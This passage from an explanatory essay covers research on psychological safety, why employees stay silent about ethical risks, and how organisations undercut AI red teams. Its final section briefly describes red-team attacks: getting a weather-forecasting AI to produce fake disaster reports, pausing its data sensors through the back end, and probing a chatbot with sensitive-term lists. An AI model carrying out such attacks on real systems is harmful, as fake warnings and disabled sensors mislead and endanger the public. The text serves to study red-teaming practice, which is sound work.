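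Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups in *Psychological Safety* (2017). The table gives some of their average correlations with psychological safety. They adjusted these correlations upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires.

| What the studies measured | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
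| Sharing information | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Voice | 0.31 | Too few studies |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Correlations are hard to picture, but if both measures follow bell curves, a correlation *r* can be turned into a probability:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π.

Someone who feels safer than average has about a 60% chance of scoring above average on voice, and about a 71% chance for learning behaviour. Either chance would be 50% if the measure were unrelated to psychological safety. Many people therefore say little despite feeling safe, or speak up despite feeling unsafe. Voice in these studies mostly means suggesting improvements to how people work. Telling a director that a profitable product wrongs its customers is riskier, and its link with psychological safety may be different.

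Some of these correlations are probably too high. Only 13% of the correlations Frazier and colleagues collected compared ratings from different people. Correlations were 27% higher on average when the same people supplied both measures at the same time than when researchers used different people and different times. The correlation with individuals' task performance was 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals are more likely to publish strong correlations.

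The type of performance measure also mattered. Among individuals, psychological safety had a correlation of 0.40 with ratings of performance, but only 0.07 with objective measures such as course results. For teams, Frazier and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. The evidence that psychological safety improves objective results is much weaker than the evidence that it accompanies learning and information sharing, but these findings do not rule out an effect.

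### What surveys cannot prove

Even an accurate correlation does not show that safety makes people speak up. People may speak up first, discover that nobody punishes them, and then feel safe. Edmondson expects the two to reinforce each other, which a single survey cannot detect. A third factor could also produce both. For example, a competent manager may explain the work clearly, which makes people feel secure, and separately ask for their objections. Researchers can control for the factors they measured, as Edmondson did for coaching and resources, but not for those they overlooked.

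MIT Sloan Management Review's *Fostering Ethical Conduct Through Psychological Safety* describes a study in which people with lower psychological safety were less likely to report unethical behaviour through effective channels and more likely to have seen it. Misconduct may spread where people are afraid to report it, but watching colleagues get away with misconduct could also make people feel unsafe. In that case, training managers to be more welcoming would not address the cause.

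A stronger test would be to train the leaders of some randomly chosen teams, leave other teams as they are, and later measure how many real concerns people raise. It would need repeated measurements because psychological safety changes quickly. Frazier and colleagues cite one study in which people's scores six weeks apart had a correlation of only 0.27. A reassuring survey result may therefore be a poor guide to how safe people feel during a red-team exercise two months later.

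### What raises psychological safety

Working conditions seem to matter more for psychological safety than most personality traits do. In the pooled studies of individuals, psychological safety correlated with role clarity (0.63), support from colleagues (0.62) and autonomy (0.47). Its correlation with emotional stability was 0.17, and it had no detectable correlation with openness to new experiences. People inclined to take the initiative did feel safer (0.35). But a red team of only bold people would still depend on engineers and recruiters to answer its questions.

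Leaders matter because team members watch closely how they react. *Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) introduced the term leader inclusiveness for words and actions that invite and appreciate others' contributions. Inviting means asking in a way that makes it easy to answer. The head of recruitment might ask the recruiters, "Which good applicants do you think this tool would miss?" rather than ending a meeting with "Any concerns?", which usually gets no reply. Appreciating means responding well to the answer. If a recruiter mentions applicants with career breaks, the head of recruitment could thank the recruiter, say who will check and by when, and later credit the recruiter for the finding.

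A study of intensive care teams, described by Carnegie Mellon University, found that staff with more inclusive leaders felt safer, while those under more job strain felt less safe. Taya Cohen, a professor at the university, says it helps junior staff to disagree when leaders ask team members for input, explain the reasons for important decisions and admit uncertainty. Leaders also have to behave as they ask others to. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* reports on a survey of nurses about whether their head nurse followed the safety rules he or she preached. A manager who calls for candour about the screening tool and then leaves a critic out of the next meeting would not be doing what they ask of others.

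The effect of leadership may be smaller than surveys suggest. Among individuals, the correlation between good relations with a leader and psychological safety was 0.45 when the same person rated both, but 0.29 when different people did. For teams, it fell from 0.44 to 0.15. Frazier and colleagues partly defend the higher figures. They argue that if safety depends on how a leader seems to the team, the team's own perception is the right thing to measure, and somebody else's rating could make the link look too weak.

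Psychological safety also depends on more than a leader's good manners. In Edmondson's 1999 study, easy access to information, training and expert help predicted a team's psychological safety at least as well as the leader's coaching did. At the retailer, giving the blue team access to the developer's documentation and a statistician's time might help as much as a course in listening, because an engineer who can check a suspicion before raising it runs less risk of looking foolish.

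### How safety varies with rank

People near the bottom of a hierarchy often feel less safe than those at the top. In a survey of 1,100 clinicians by Nembhard and Edmondson, doctors reported the most psychological safety, nurses less and respiratory therapists the least, according to slides by Edmondson from Boston University (2023). The University of Washington's *Creating a Climate of Learning and Innovation in Organizations* describes an extreme case. Rocha, a NASA engineer, did not voice his worry about the space shuttle Columbia at a meeting eight days before it broke up in 2003, killing all seven astronauts. He later explained that he was "too low down" and, holding a hand above his head, that the leader of the mission management team was "way up here".

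Psychological safety does not always differ by rank. *Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm. Analysts averaged 3.91 on a five-point scale and directors 4.00, and the differences between ranks were not statistically significant. Hospitals may be unusual, because doctors, nurses and therapists belong to separate professions with different training and authority, whereas a consulting analyst can expect to become a manager. Many of the survey questions were also about the consultants' own work teams, where they may have felt safe while fearing people higher up. Employees who were afraid of the firm might have given cautious answers or ignored the survey.

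An AI company may have elements of both. Its engineers might resemble the consultants, while the contractors who label data or answer customer complaints are closer to the respiratory therapists. These contractors often see harm first and have the least standing to object. A survey of permanent engineers alone would miss them. If the company surveys everybody, it should compare the answers by rank and contract type, as long as each group is large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

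The link between psychological safety and performance may also depend on national culture. Frazier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 in countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty, such as Germany and Japan, and 0.29 in countries where people are more comfortable with it, such as the United States. However, the higher figure came from only four samples.

### What is known about software teams

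Studies of software developers are more relevant to teams that build AI products than studies of furniture makers and hospitals. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026. The studies mostly associate psychological safety with higher productivity, better software, more innovation, more satisfied teams, and better collaboration, communication and decisions. They also report obstacles to it, including poor communication, organisational constraints, leadership problems, a lack of inclusion and heavy workloads.

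The review is a mapping study, which sorts research by topic to show what researchers have examined. Frazier and colleagues combined results into an average effect, but this review does not. Studies of software teams also define and measure psychological safety in very different ways, so agreement among many of the 112 studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they shared definitions and measures.

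The evidence is weakest on what managers should do. Many of the studies recommend practices for strengthening psychological safety, but Manzoor and colleagues found limited evidence that these work or that any improvement lasts. None of their review's six research questions concerns ethical risk. Developers who readily admit to a bug may still hesitate to question the product's purpose, because bugs are an ordinary part of their job and someone else usually decides what the product is for.

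### Trust, comfort, agreement and mental health

Psychological safety overlaps with trust, but Frazier and colleagues explain that trust is about whether I will give other people the benefit of the doubt, while psychological safety is about whether they will give it to me. Trust can also be confined to one person. The retailer's engineer might tell a friend over lunch about the low scores for people with career breaks, but say nothing at the meeting where the team could act on it. The two concepts are harder to separate in questionnaires than in theory, and Edmondson acknowledged that the 1999 study could not do so conclusively.

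A comfortable team is not necessarily a safe one, and a safe team will often be uncomfortable. Edmondson's slides at Boston University list things that psychological safety is not, including being nice, freedom from conflict and permission to slack off. They also show four kinds of team:

| | Low standards | High standards |
|---|---|---|
| **High psychological safety** | Comfort | High performance |
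| **Low psychological safety** | Apathy | Anxiety |

A blue team in the comfort zone might politely accept every finding but fix none of them. One in the anxiety zone might work hard on the fixes but hide a failed retest.

Agreement in a team can be a warning sign. Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from cohesiveness because members of a close-knit group may avoid disagreement to stay close. In the pilot-selection experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, nearly all the groups that agreed from the start chose the wrong candidate. Those groups might still have scored very well on a survey asking whether they got on well.

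Psychological safety is also distinct from mental health. A tester who reads disturbing material could have excellent counselling and still fear the consequences of criticising a launch, or could feel free to criticise anything but sleep badly because of the work.

### Can a team have too much?

A team that feels safe enough to discuss its errors may also feel safe enough to discuss breaking the rules. *Thick as Thieves* (Pearsall and Ellis, 2011) studied 126 teams that had an opportunity to cheat on academic work. Teams with a formalistic outlook, which judges actions by rules and principles, made fewer unethical decisions together, while teams with a utilitarian outlook, which judges actions by their results, made more. According to Frazier and colleagues' summary of the study, strongly utilitarian teams were more likely to cheat when their psychological safety was high.

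This may be because proposing to cheat is itself an interpersonal risk. The person who suggests it could lose the others' respect or be reported, and a team that never rejects anyone for speaking removes that deterrent. Edmondson's questionnaire cannot distinguish a team where people feel safe proposing to cheat from an honest one, because members of either could truthfully agree that it is safe to take a risk, that they can raise difficult issues and that nobody would undermine their efforts.

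According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers caution that academic cheating involves fairly low stakes, so people might behave differently when customers could get hurt. They also still consider psychological safety valuable in general, because open discussion can improve learning and performance. A team member who wants to stop the cheating needs safety as much as the one who proposes it. Making people afraid would silence both, and a frightened team can still cheat, particularly if its manager demands results without asking how the team got them.

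More psychological safety may also bring diminishing returns. Edmondson notes that learning behaviour takes time and may not produce anything useful, so it could make a team less efficient at routine work. A crew on a machine-paced assembly line gains little from discussing its assumptions at length. Even when a team's work is uncertain, the benefit should shrink once people raise most of what they know.

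The average correlations cannot settle this, because a correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. For example, five hypothetical teams with safety scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 might have performance scores of 50, 60, 70, 70 and 65. The correlation would be 0.76, although performance stops improving after a safety score of 5 and falls at 7. To find out whether real teams follow such a curve, researchers would have to test for one and include enough teams with very high safety scores.

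Defenders of psychological safety can reply that the teams at the far end of the curve lack standards, and that raising standards would fix this without making anyone afraid. Edmondson's slides state that there is no trade-off between safety and standards. This is plausible, and it fits with Pearsall and Ellis's rule-minded teams cheating less. But the four-part diagram only sorts teams, and is not evidence that managers can raise one quality without lowering the other. The reply also becomes empty if people call a team "safe" only when it behaves well, because no bad result could then count against safety.

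Searching for ethical risks is much less routine than assembly-line work, so too little psychological safety is probably a greater risk for most red and blue teams than too much. The cheating result matters most for a close-knit blue team near a deadline. Somebody might suggest retesting the screening tool only on the jobs where it does best, and colleagues who judge the idea by its results might agree because it would save the launch. Having an outsider design the retest would prevent this without making anyone more afraid to speak.

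## Why people who see an ethical risk stay silent

Many people say little even when they feel safe. They may expect managers to ignore them, think that objecting is not their place, or dislike telling a colleague that something is wrong.

Suppose the retailer's engineer, who noticed the low scores for people with career breaks, had suspected before the launch that they were unfair.

### A simple model of the decision

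The model below is an illustration, not a research finding. It assumes that a person speaks when

*p* × *V* > *q* × *C*,

where *p* is the chance that speaking will change the decision, *V* is how much the person values that change, *q* is the chance of punishment, and *C* is how much the punishment would cost them. *V* and *C* are in the same arbitrary units.

The engineer thinks there is a 10% chance of changing the decision and values the change at 50. They also see a 20% chance of punishment, perhaps a poor performance review, which they value at -40.

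| Situation | *p* × *V* | *q* × *C* | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | Stays silent |
| Punishment is half as likely | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | Speaks |
| Success is twice as likely | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | Speaks |
| Success is impossible | 0 × 50 = 0 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | Stays silent |

The head of recruitment might halve *q* by publicly thanking the last person who criticised the tool, or double *p* by agreeing to delay a launch whenever a test supports a concern. If *p* is zero, though, the engineer would gain nothing by speaking, even with no risk of punishment.

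*V* measures how much the engineer cares, which may have little to do with how much harm the tool does. The tool could deny 1,800 qualified women a chance each year, and an engineer who has never met any of them might still value the change at only 50. The probabilities are also the engineer's own guesses, so a manager's openness to the objection makes no difference if the engineer doesn't know about it.

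People with less standing need much more protection. Suppose a contractor who answers applicants' complaints notices the same problem, sees a 5% chance of changing anything, and could lose the contract, a loss of 80. The expected benefit of speaking up is then 2.5, and the expected loss is 16. If the company changed only the chance of punishment, it would have to cut it from 20% to about 3% before the contractor would speak up.

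The model leaves out conscience, which leads some people to object whatever the result. If following their conscience is worth 5 to the engineer, that value belongs on the left side of the inequality, and the engineer might speak up with no hope of success once the company had halved the risk of punishment. So the claim that safety cannot overcome futility holds only for people who care only about the outcome.

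Speaking up can be unpleasant even when nobody punishes it. According to Psych Safety, a website that summarises research on psychological safety, a 2023 review found that people who point out problems become more anxious, while people who suggest improvements feel proud. If the engineer's anxiety counts as 2 units against speaking up, halving the risk of punishment is no longer enough, because 5 is less than 4 + 2.

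*Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, which pools 84 studies of almost 35,000 people, found more burnout among those who held back more and spoke up less, with a correlation of 0.36. Holding back concerns may wear people down, but burnout may also leave them without the energy to speak up.

### Fear and futility

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found that reducing fear and reducing futility work differently, whereas the model treats them as two ways to get the same result. It combined results from 162 papers on how often people speak up, how often they withhold concerns, how safe they feel and how much influence they think they have.

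People who spoke up more tended to withhold only slightly less, with a correlation of −0.15 between voice (speaking up) and silence (withholding concerns). If both follow bell curves, someone who withholds more than average still has about a 45% chance of speaking up more than average. A person either raises a particular concern or withholds it, but over a year an engineer might report 20 software bugs and keep quiet about three ethical worries, and so score high on both measures.

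The two behaviours also had different predictors. Psych Safety's summary of the paper gives each predictor's share of the variation that the researchers' analysis could explain:

| | Belief that speaking up has an effect | Psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking up | 67% | 28% |
| Withholding concerns | 11% | 85% |

These are shares of the explained variation, so they do not mean that psychological safety accounts for 85% of all silence. There is also less evidence on silence, with about 12,500 respondents compared with more than 50,000 for voice.

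Sherf and colleagues attribute the difference to two systems of motivation, one that drives people towards rewards and one that steers them away from threats. The model starts only once a person has a concern, which suggests another possible explanation. An engineer who believes that managers act on what they hear has a reason to look for problems, and so finds more to report. Fear matters mostly afterwards, when the engineer decides which of those problems to mention.

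A second study followed people for six months and found the same pattern from month to month. It also tested whether speaking up or staying silent changed how safe or influential people felt later, and found no sign that it did. This makes it less likely that speaking up makes people feel safe, although a third factor could still affect both.

For the retailer, this means a promise not to punish anyone would probably lead people to hide fewer concerns, but might do little to encourage them to look for new ones. To encourage them to look, the company could publish a monthly list of the concerns it has received and its decision on each. The red team should also ask staff privately what they have decided not to mention.

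Employees may underestimate their influence. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) cites a study by Romney and colleagues of 555 occasions over four years when employees raised an idea or a problem. The organisation acted on 71% of them on average, and on 83% of the urgent ones.

However, that organisation had a formal process for collecting and tracking suggestions, and people who expected to fail may never have submitted theirs. The success rate is therefore weak evidence about the concerns that people kept to themselves. Most suggestions for improving a process also don't threaten anyone's revenue, unlike a proposal to stop using a tool that the company has already bought. The belief that speaking up is futile can also sustain itself, because people who never raise a concern never find out whether managers would have acted on it.

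### Learned rules about bosses

In the model, people weigh up each decision, but many may follow a rule instead. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. In interviews at a large corporation, they found that such beliefs made people reluctant to voice even suggestions that would have helped the company. Speaking can seem risky without any intense fear, the researchers observed, "because it seems wrong or out of place" (quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*).

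A reader's notes on *Implicit voice theories* (2012) list five rules that helped explain why people stay silent. The table applies them to the retailer.

| Learned rule | What the engineer might think |
|---|---|
| Bosses identify with the work you criticise. | The head of recruitment chose this tool and will take it personally. |
| You need solid data or a solution before you speak. | I have seen only a few odd scores. |
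| Do not go over your boss's head. | I can't take this to the director. |
| Do not embarrass your boss. | I can't bring it up with everyone in the room. |
| Speaking up damages your career. | People who criticise launches do not get promoted. |

Together, these rules leave the engineer almost no way to object. Objecting in a meeting would embarrass the boss, and going to the director would bypass the boss. The engineer can still talk to the boss privately, but only with proof. Even the red team's test of 400 applications left the size of the gap uncertain, so an engineer who waits for proof before mentioning a suspicion will probably wait until after the launch.

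Learned rules may also explain why a friendly new manager hears so few concerns. The engineer may have learned these rules under an earlier boss and still follow them without checking whether they apply to the new one. Colleagues can share them too. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* notes that most attempts to overcome silence assume people deliberately weigh the risks and effectiveness of speaking up, and proposes a model of how whole teams and organisations come to hold the same unspoken beliefs. If this model is right, replacing one manager would leave most of the problem in place.

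A general invitation to speak freely doesn't contradict any of the five rules. The head of recruitment would do better to contradict them one at a time, for example by asking for half-formed worries or by naming a director whom anyone may approach without asking first. Red teams can help with the demand for proof by accepting a suspicion as a lead and doing the testing themselves, so that the engineer only needs to describe a few odd scores.

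### Why ethical objections are harder to voice

An engineer who says that the tool crashes on long applications is criticising only the software, but one who says that it treats mothers unfairly also implies something about the people who approved it, and they may hear an accusation. Researchers who study workplace communication use the term "moral mum effect" for people's reluctance to describe a colleague's conduct as unethical.

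Ryan Bisel and colleagues named the effect following a 2011 experiment. *Denying What Workers Believe Are Unethical Workplace Requests* (Bisel and Kramer, 2014) repeated and extended the experiment with 234 working adults. Each participant imagined being asked by their boss, a colleague or a subordinate to write a company cheque for someone's personal lunch. The scenario made clear that the payment broke company policy and would use up the month's spare funds. Participants then wrote what they would say. The researchers excluded 37 people who did not think the request was unethical, so all the remaining participants privately believed it was.

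Only 14% gave a moral reason for refusing, such as that the payment was wrong, while 68% mentioned policy. More than half cited only policy. A few joked, including one who asked whether driving the getaway car from a bank robbery would come next.

Bosses were about as reluctant as subordinates to give a moral reason, with no significant difference by rank. But 30% of those answering a boss mentioned the cost to the company, compared with 8% of those answering a subordinate and 3% of those answering a colleague. People seem to look for a reason a boss can accept without losing face.

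These participants spoke up and refused the request, hiding only their real reason. That may be tactful when a policy settles the matter, but it works less well for an ethical risk that no policy covers. If the retailer's engineer says only that the low scores might lead to a lawsuit, the company's lawyer can reply that the risk is small, and the engineer has no objection left. Bisel and Kramer also worry that people who always cite policy get no practice in making a moral argument for when they need one.

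The experiment used an imaginary request and gave participants a policy to cite, so it probably overstates how often people would mention policy elsewhere. It may also understate how hard it is to object to an AI product, because taking company money for a private lunch is plainly wrong, while the retailer's staff could sincerely disagree about whether the tool is unfair.

People who object on moral grounds can face social penalties, particularly if they are junior. *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?* (Wellman, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) describes a hiring experiment that resembles the retailer's problem. Full-time employees chose one of three candidates for a hotel manager's job. The researchers had written the profiles so that a white man was clearly the best qualified, and a black man and a white woman matched negative stereotypes. Participants then read the response of another supposed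 participant, who had either chosen the white man or refused to choose because the task was biased.

All 186 people in the analysis had chosen the white man themselves. On a seven-point scale of warmth, they gave a junior person who refused 3.2 and one who complied 5.1, compared with 3.6 and 4.8 for a senior person. They were also slightly more likely to say they would be unfriendly to, pressure or criticise a junior person who refused than one who complied. For senior people, refusing made no significant difference to these intentions. All the intentions were weak, averaging less than 2 on a scale where 1 meant "very unlikely".

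In another experiment, students worked on a business case about selling handmade rugs, and a supposed teammate refused to finish it because of the risk of child labour. Students again rated objectors as colder, and the drop in warmth was about twice as large when the objector was an ordinary member as when the objector was the team's leader. One student told the objector, "I would never again want you as a team member," while another expressed deep respect.

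The refusal also threatened each team member's chance of a $50 prize, so some of the hostility may have been about the money. An engineer who raises a concern but keeps working might get a milder reaction. But colleagues at a company with a launch bonus may have much more than $50 at stake.

Evidence suggests that senior people are less likely to object, although the model predicts that they will object more if they have less to lose by it and more influence. In *Why powerful people fail to stop bad behavior by their underlings* (Quillette, 2017), researchers describe experiments in which participants learned that their group wanted to lie for money, a consensus the researchers had invented. Almost 40% of participants with low rank or no assigned rank recommended telling the truth, compared with 14% of those with high rank.

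High rank may make people identify more with the group, so its decision seems less wrong to them. In the model's terms, their *V* would fall by more than their risk does. A red team should therefore not assume that a silent director has considered the matter and found nothing wrong.

Senior people can still make it easier for others to speak. Zanin, Bisel and Adame (2016), in *Supervisor Moral Talk Contagion and Trust-in-Supervisor*, asked 324 working adults to respond to a scenario in which a supervisor made an unethical request. Participants were twice as likely to object in moral terms when the supervisor was described as someone who talked about work in ethical terms. If the starting rate was close to the 14% that Bisel and Kramer found, doubling it would still leave more than 70% of people giving no moral reason.

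People who trusted the supervisor and people who distrusted the supervisor were both twice as likely to make a moral objection as people in a comparison group. Perhaps people who distrust a boss object more readily because they have no good relationship to lose.

### What AI staff say

Vlasceanu and colleagues at the University of Manchester interviewed AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. The engineers could readily name ethical problems, and many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce. The university's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (September 2026) calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency".

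Vlasceanu and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, identify five causes. Engineers who work far from a product's users tend to see its effects as someone else's responsibility. Checklists and software tools replace judgment. Managers reward speed over careful work, and commercial pressure wears down people's motivation. Companies also ask engineers to make ethical judgments they haven't been trained to make. One participant thought colleagues' concerns were all valid, but added, "I think none of them get raised."

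Most of these causes would lower *p* or *V* rather than raise *q*. An engineer who sees a completed checklist may think the matter is settled, and one who has spent years watching people win promotions for fast launches may stop caring. Fear also contributes, since Vlasceanu says raising concerns "costs you professionally". Promising not to punish people would address only this fear.

Vlasceanu and Collins conclude that more ethics training will not fix this. Training would do little for an engineer who recognises a problem but has no power to act. But their list includes a lack of training, so it might help an engineer who cannot explain why a problem matters.

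Interviews of this kind also have a weakness, because it is more comfortable to blame an employer than to admit having kept quiet. *Excuses, Excuses*, a paper on the moral responsibility of AI developers, connects such accounts to "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a product that each can excuse themselves. It nonetheless finds that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role, but lack a professional community that could scrutinise their choices. The Manchester researchers plan a larger survey, which should show more clearly how common these experiences are. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency, a communications agency, had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting. How widely that figure applies depends on how the agency found its respondents.

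Employees whose job is ethics still face this difficulty. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes staff at large technology companies as "ethics entrepreneurs" who had to sell their services to one product team after another. According to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), Ali interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI. Some product teams refused to work with ethics staff, and others called them in so close to a launch that there was time for only a few fixes. When ethics staff asked for a delay, the manager in charge could refuse. Later researchers cite studies including Widder and colleagues (2023) on the lack of incentives to do such work.

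Ali and colleagues found that individuals bore the risk of raising these issues, and that this harmed workers from marginalised backgrounds most. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, cite a study of software development in which people from marginalised groups reported ethical concerns more often than others did. If both findings are right, the workers who risk the most by raising a problem may also be among the most likely to notice one.

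Donig calculates in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that jobs such as AI ethicist and algorithm auditor fell from 58% of "responsible tech" positions in 2021 to 8% in 2025. Technical jobs in compliance grew over the same period, which explains part of the drop. Even so, a company with fewer ethicists depends more on engineers and product managers to raise ethical concerns alongside their ordinary work.

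Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, interviewed 22 people who do this. RAI stands for responsible AI. Only eight had it in their job descriptions. Six others volunteered to train or advise product teams, and the remaining eight raised issues as they came up. The researchers identified 14 strategies that these advocates used against five obstacles:

| Obstacle | Strategies |
|---|---|
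| Colleagues know little about responsible AI | Speak up when a relevant topic arises; use real or personal examples; build an audience and adapt to it |
| Colleagues do not see how it applies to their product | Show its business value; point to existing policies; appeal to values the team already holds, such as privacy |
| Colleagues see advocates as opponents | Offer partnership; stress shared goals; avoid the language of responsible AI; talk through possible consequences instead |
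| Nobody is sure what the risks are | Ask people with different expertise; write short, specific documents |
| Nobody is sure what to do about them | Accept small improvements; build a network of allies |

Several of these strategies resemble the moral mum effect, except that advocates use them deliberately. One participant avoided mentioning responsible AI to the product team and talked instead about good design for users. Another told a team that its decision not to run AI on confidential emails already reduced harm, so that further steps would seem less like extra work.

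Describing an ethical risk as a design problem can get it fixed, which may matter more to the people affected than the reason for the fix. But a team that protects users only because it improves the design has no reason to continue when protection makes the design worse. Avoiding moral language may not prevent offence either. One advocate prepared a business case with help from several managers and presented it to an executive, who kept treating it as an accusation of racism.

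Policies made the work easier. One participant described a review committee that could block the release of products that fell below a minimum standard. Like Bisel and Kramer's participants, advocates could then point to a rule instead of arguing that a colleague was doing wrong. Networks helped by raising the chance that speaking up would succeed. In the model, if joining with two colleagues raises the engineer's chance of success from 10% to 20%, the engineer speaks up, even if the risk of punishment stays the same.

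The study is limited evidence of what works. Sixteen of the 22 participants worked at the same company as two of the researchers. All the participants described their own efforts, and nobody measured whether their strategies changed any products. People who had tried to raise concerns and given up were also unlikely to volunteer as advocates. Duran and colleagues add that they did the interviews when the US political climate was more favourable to responsible AI.

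The work was hard on the advocates even when nobody punished them. Many did it on top of their official jobs, and none had formal training in negotiation. One said that having requests for resources repeatedly turned down "hurts your self-esteem". Another complained that leaders praised responsible AI but left it out of the goals they used to judge staff. Several doubted they could keep going.

One advocate found it so draining to work with people who did not care about ethical risks that they ended up spending most of their time with people who did. This is a sensible use of limited energy, but it leaves the teams least interested in these risks with nobody to raise them.

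## How organisations weaken or overrule their own red teams

Employees who overcome their fear of speaking up and their doubt that it will help still need managers who want to hear about ethical risks. A company can set up a red team, hire capable people and then restrict what they test, press them to be less critical, or launch the product despite their findings.

Few researchers have seen this happen from the inside. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. They found their first participants through social networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to suggest others. The group included testers at technology companies, two people at firms that sell red teaming as a service, five university researchers, and a crisis-management expert who had tested a government chatbot.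 The first two interviews were trials. The other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average and covered daily work, relations with other departments, and stress.

Most participants were young, more than half had done red teaming for less than a year, and only two were women. People who recommend one another may also share opinions or employers. The interviews mainly cover the testers' side, and a manager accused of favouring the blue team might have described events differently. The study therefore shows some ways organisations weaken a red team, but not how common they are.

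### Testing that comes last

Eleven participants said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it came just before release. A serious finding at that stage can force a company to redo finished work. Ren and colleagues use the term "organisational resistance" for a company's refusal to make the changes needed to address a finding.

The pressure can be subtle. On the fifth day of one test, a red teamer's boss hinted that the team should let the blue team win, since this would "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". Such a hint is harder to protest against than the orders Paul Van Riper received in Millennium Challenge, because it leaves nothing in writing and the boss can deny having made it.

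Another tester's team worked on an AI weather forecasting system. The team first got the system to produce fake disaster reports and made them entertaining. The leaders liked these and thought they might help promote the product on social media. Then the team broke into the system's back end and paused the sensors that fed it data. The blue team couldn't fix this because the flaw was in the system's basic design. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The tester said of the leaders, "They want the blue team to win."

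Fake disaster warnings can hurt people too, so the leaders seem to have been reacting to more than danger. They welcomed a finding they could use and rejected one that revealed a problem they could fix only by rebuilding the system.

A manager may resist a late finding that they would have accepted earlier. Suppose the retailer could fix its screening tool for $20,000 at the design stage or $400,000 in the week before launch, and the head of recruitment expects the fault to cost the company $100,000 in complaints and legal fees. The head of recruitment would pay for the early repair but refuse the late one. If left unrepaired, the fault would harm applicants equally in both cases, but the head of recruitment counts that harm only as complaints and legal fees.

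An outside standard can give a red team some support. A participant who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually said that early results did not meet Apple's App Store requirements. This put the team under a lot of pressure, and colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. But the director could not simply ignore the results, because the app needed Apple's approval, whereas the retailer's tool needs no outside approval.

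### Testing to the regulator's minimum

Some companies act on findings only as far as they must to stay out of trouble. Ren and colleagues call this "organizational mediocracy". The crisis-management expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion online, and had to write prompts that might get the chatbot to repeat one of them. At a social media company, four people divided up a similar list for a system that writes comments under users' posts. They met to coordinate, but discussed only the keywords.

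Keyword lists take little effort to use and make violations easy to recognise. They are much less useful for finding ethical risks, which often depend on context. The comment-writing system could mock a user's dead parent without using a banned word, and nobody on the team would have been responsible for noticing.

An engineer at an online shopping company said it would not be the least compliant with safety rules in the industry, but "we'll aim to be the second least". The engineer reasoned that violations were common, that regulators were unlikely to single out the company, and that being the safest would make the product worse for customers.

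If regulators punish only the worst offender, this strategy can lower safety standards across a whole industry. In a group of ten companies, each needs to be safer than only one other to avoid punishment. When the worst company lowers its standards, the second worst can lower its own and still escape notice, and then the third can follow. A fixed minimum for every company would stop this decline, although companies would still have no reason to exceed it. The retailer could similarly adjust its tool until the ratio reached 0.81, just above its 0.80 standard, and then stop investigating why women did worse.

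The study also describes people who did more than the minimum. A team testing a chatbot for psychological therapy arranged for a human counsellor to help any user who showed signs of distress during the tests, and regarded this as a duty. University researchers said they reported findings directly to regulators, which the companies in the study generally avoided.

### Knowing the product too well

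A red team can also report few risks because its working habits keep it from finding them. Ren and colleagues call this organisational inertia. One participant explained that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults that this training might cause. The developers expect such attacks and have prepared for them, so the testers end up exploring the best-defended part of the system.

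A manager told the expert who tested the government chatbot, and the rest of the red team, to use their imagination and avoid any method already described online, because the engineers would have fixed those problems. The red team was not supposed to check whether they had, even though people outside the company can read about the old methods and some will try them.

Lists of known harms can have a similar effect. If the blue team sees the list before the test, it can strengthen the product against those particular harms, and a good result then mainly reflects that preparation.

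Like Majumdar and colleagues, Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, partly because it might make red teamers seem less like troublemakers. But their evidence on inertia suggests that this would make the team somewhat less independent. At several organisations, the same people already looked for faults and proposed repairs. A company could keep some red teamers on the project from the start and bring in others, who have never seen the product, for the final test.

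Users could provide a fresh view, but few red teams in the study consulted them. When the researchers asked participants whom they were trying to protect, one named people who believe things easily, another named teenagers, and a third said only the shopping platform's customers. Consulting experts did not fully make up for the lack of users. Psychologists advised the team behind the therapy chatbot, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI system sent them standard psychological questionnaires. The team had to shorten the questionnaires for people who were impatient with a machine.

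### Six juniors and seventeen seniors

In one government project, six junior red teamers tested a system that seventeen senior engineers defended. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

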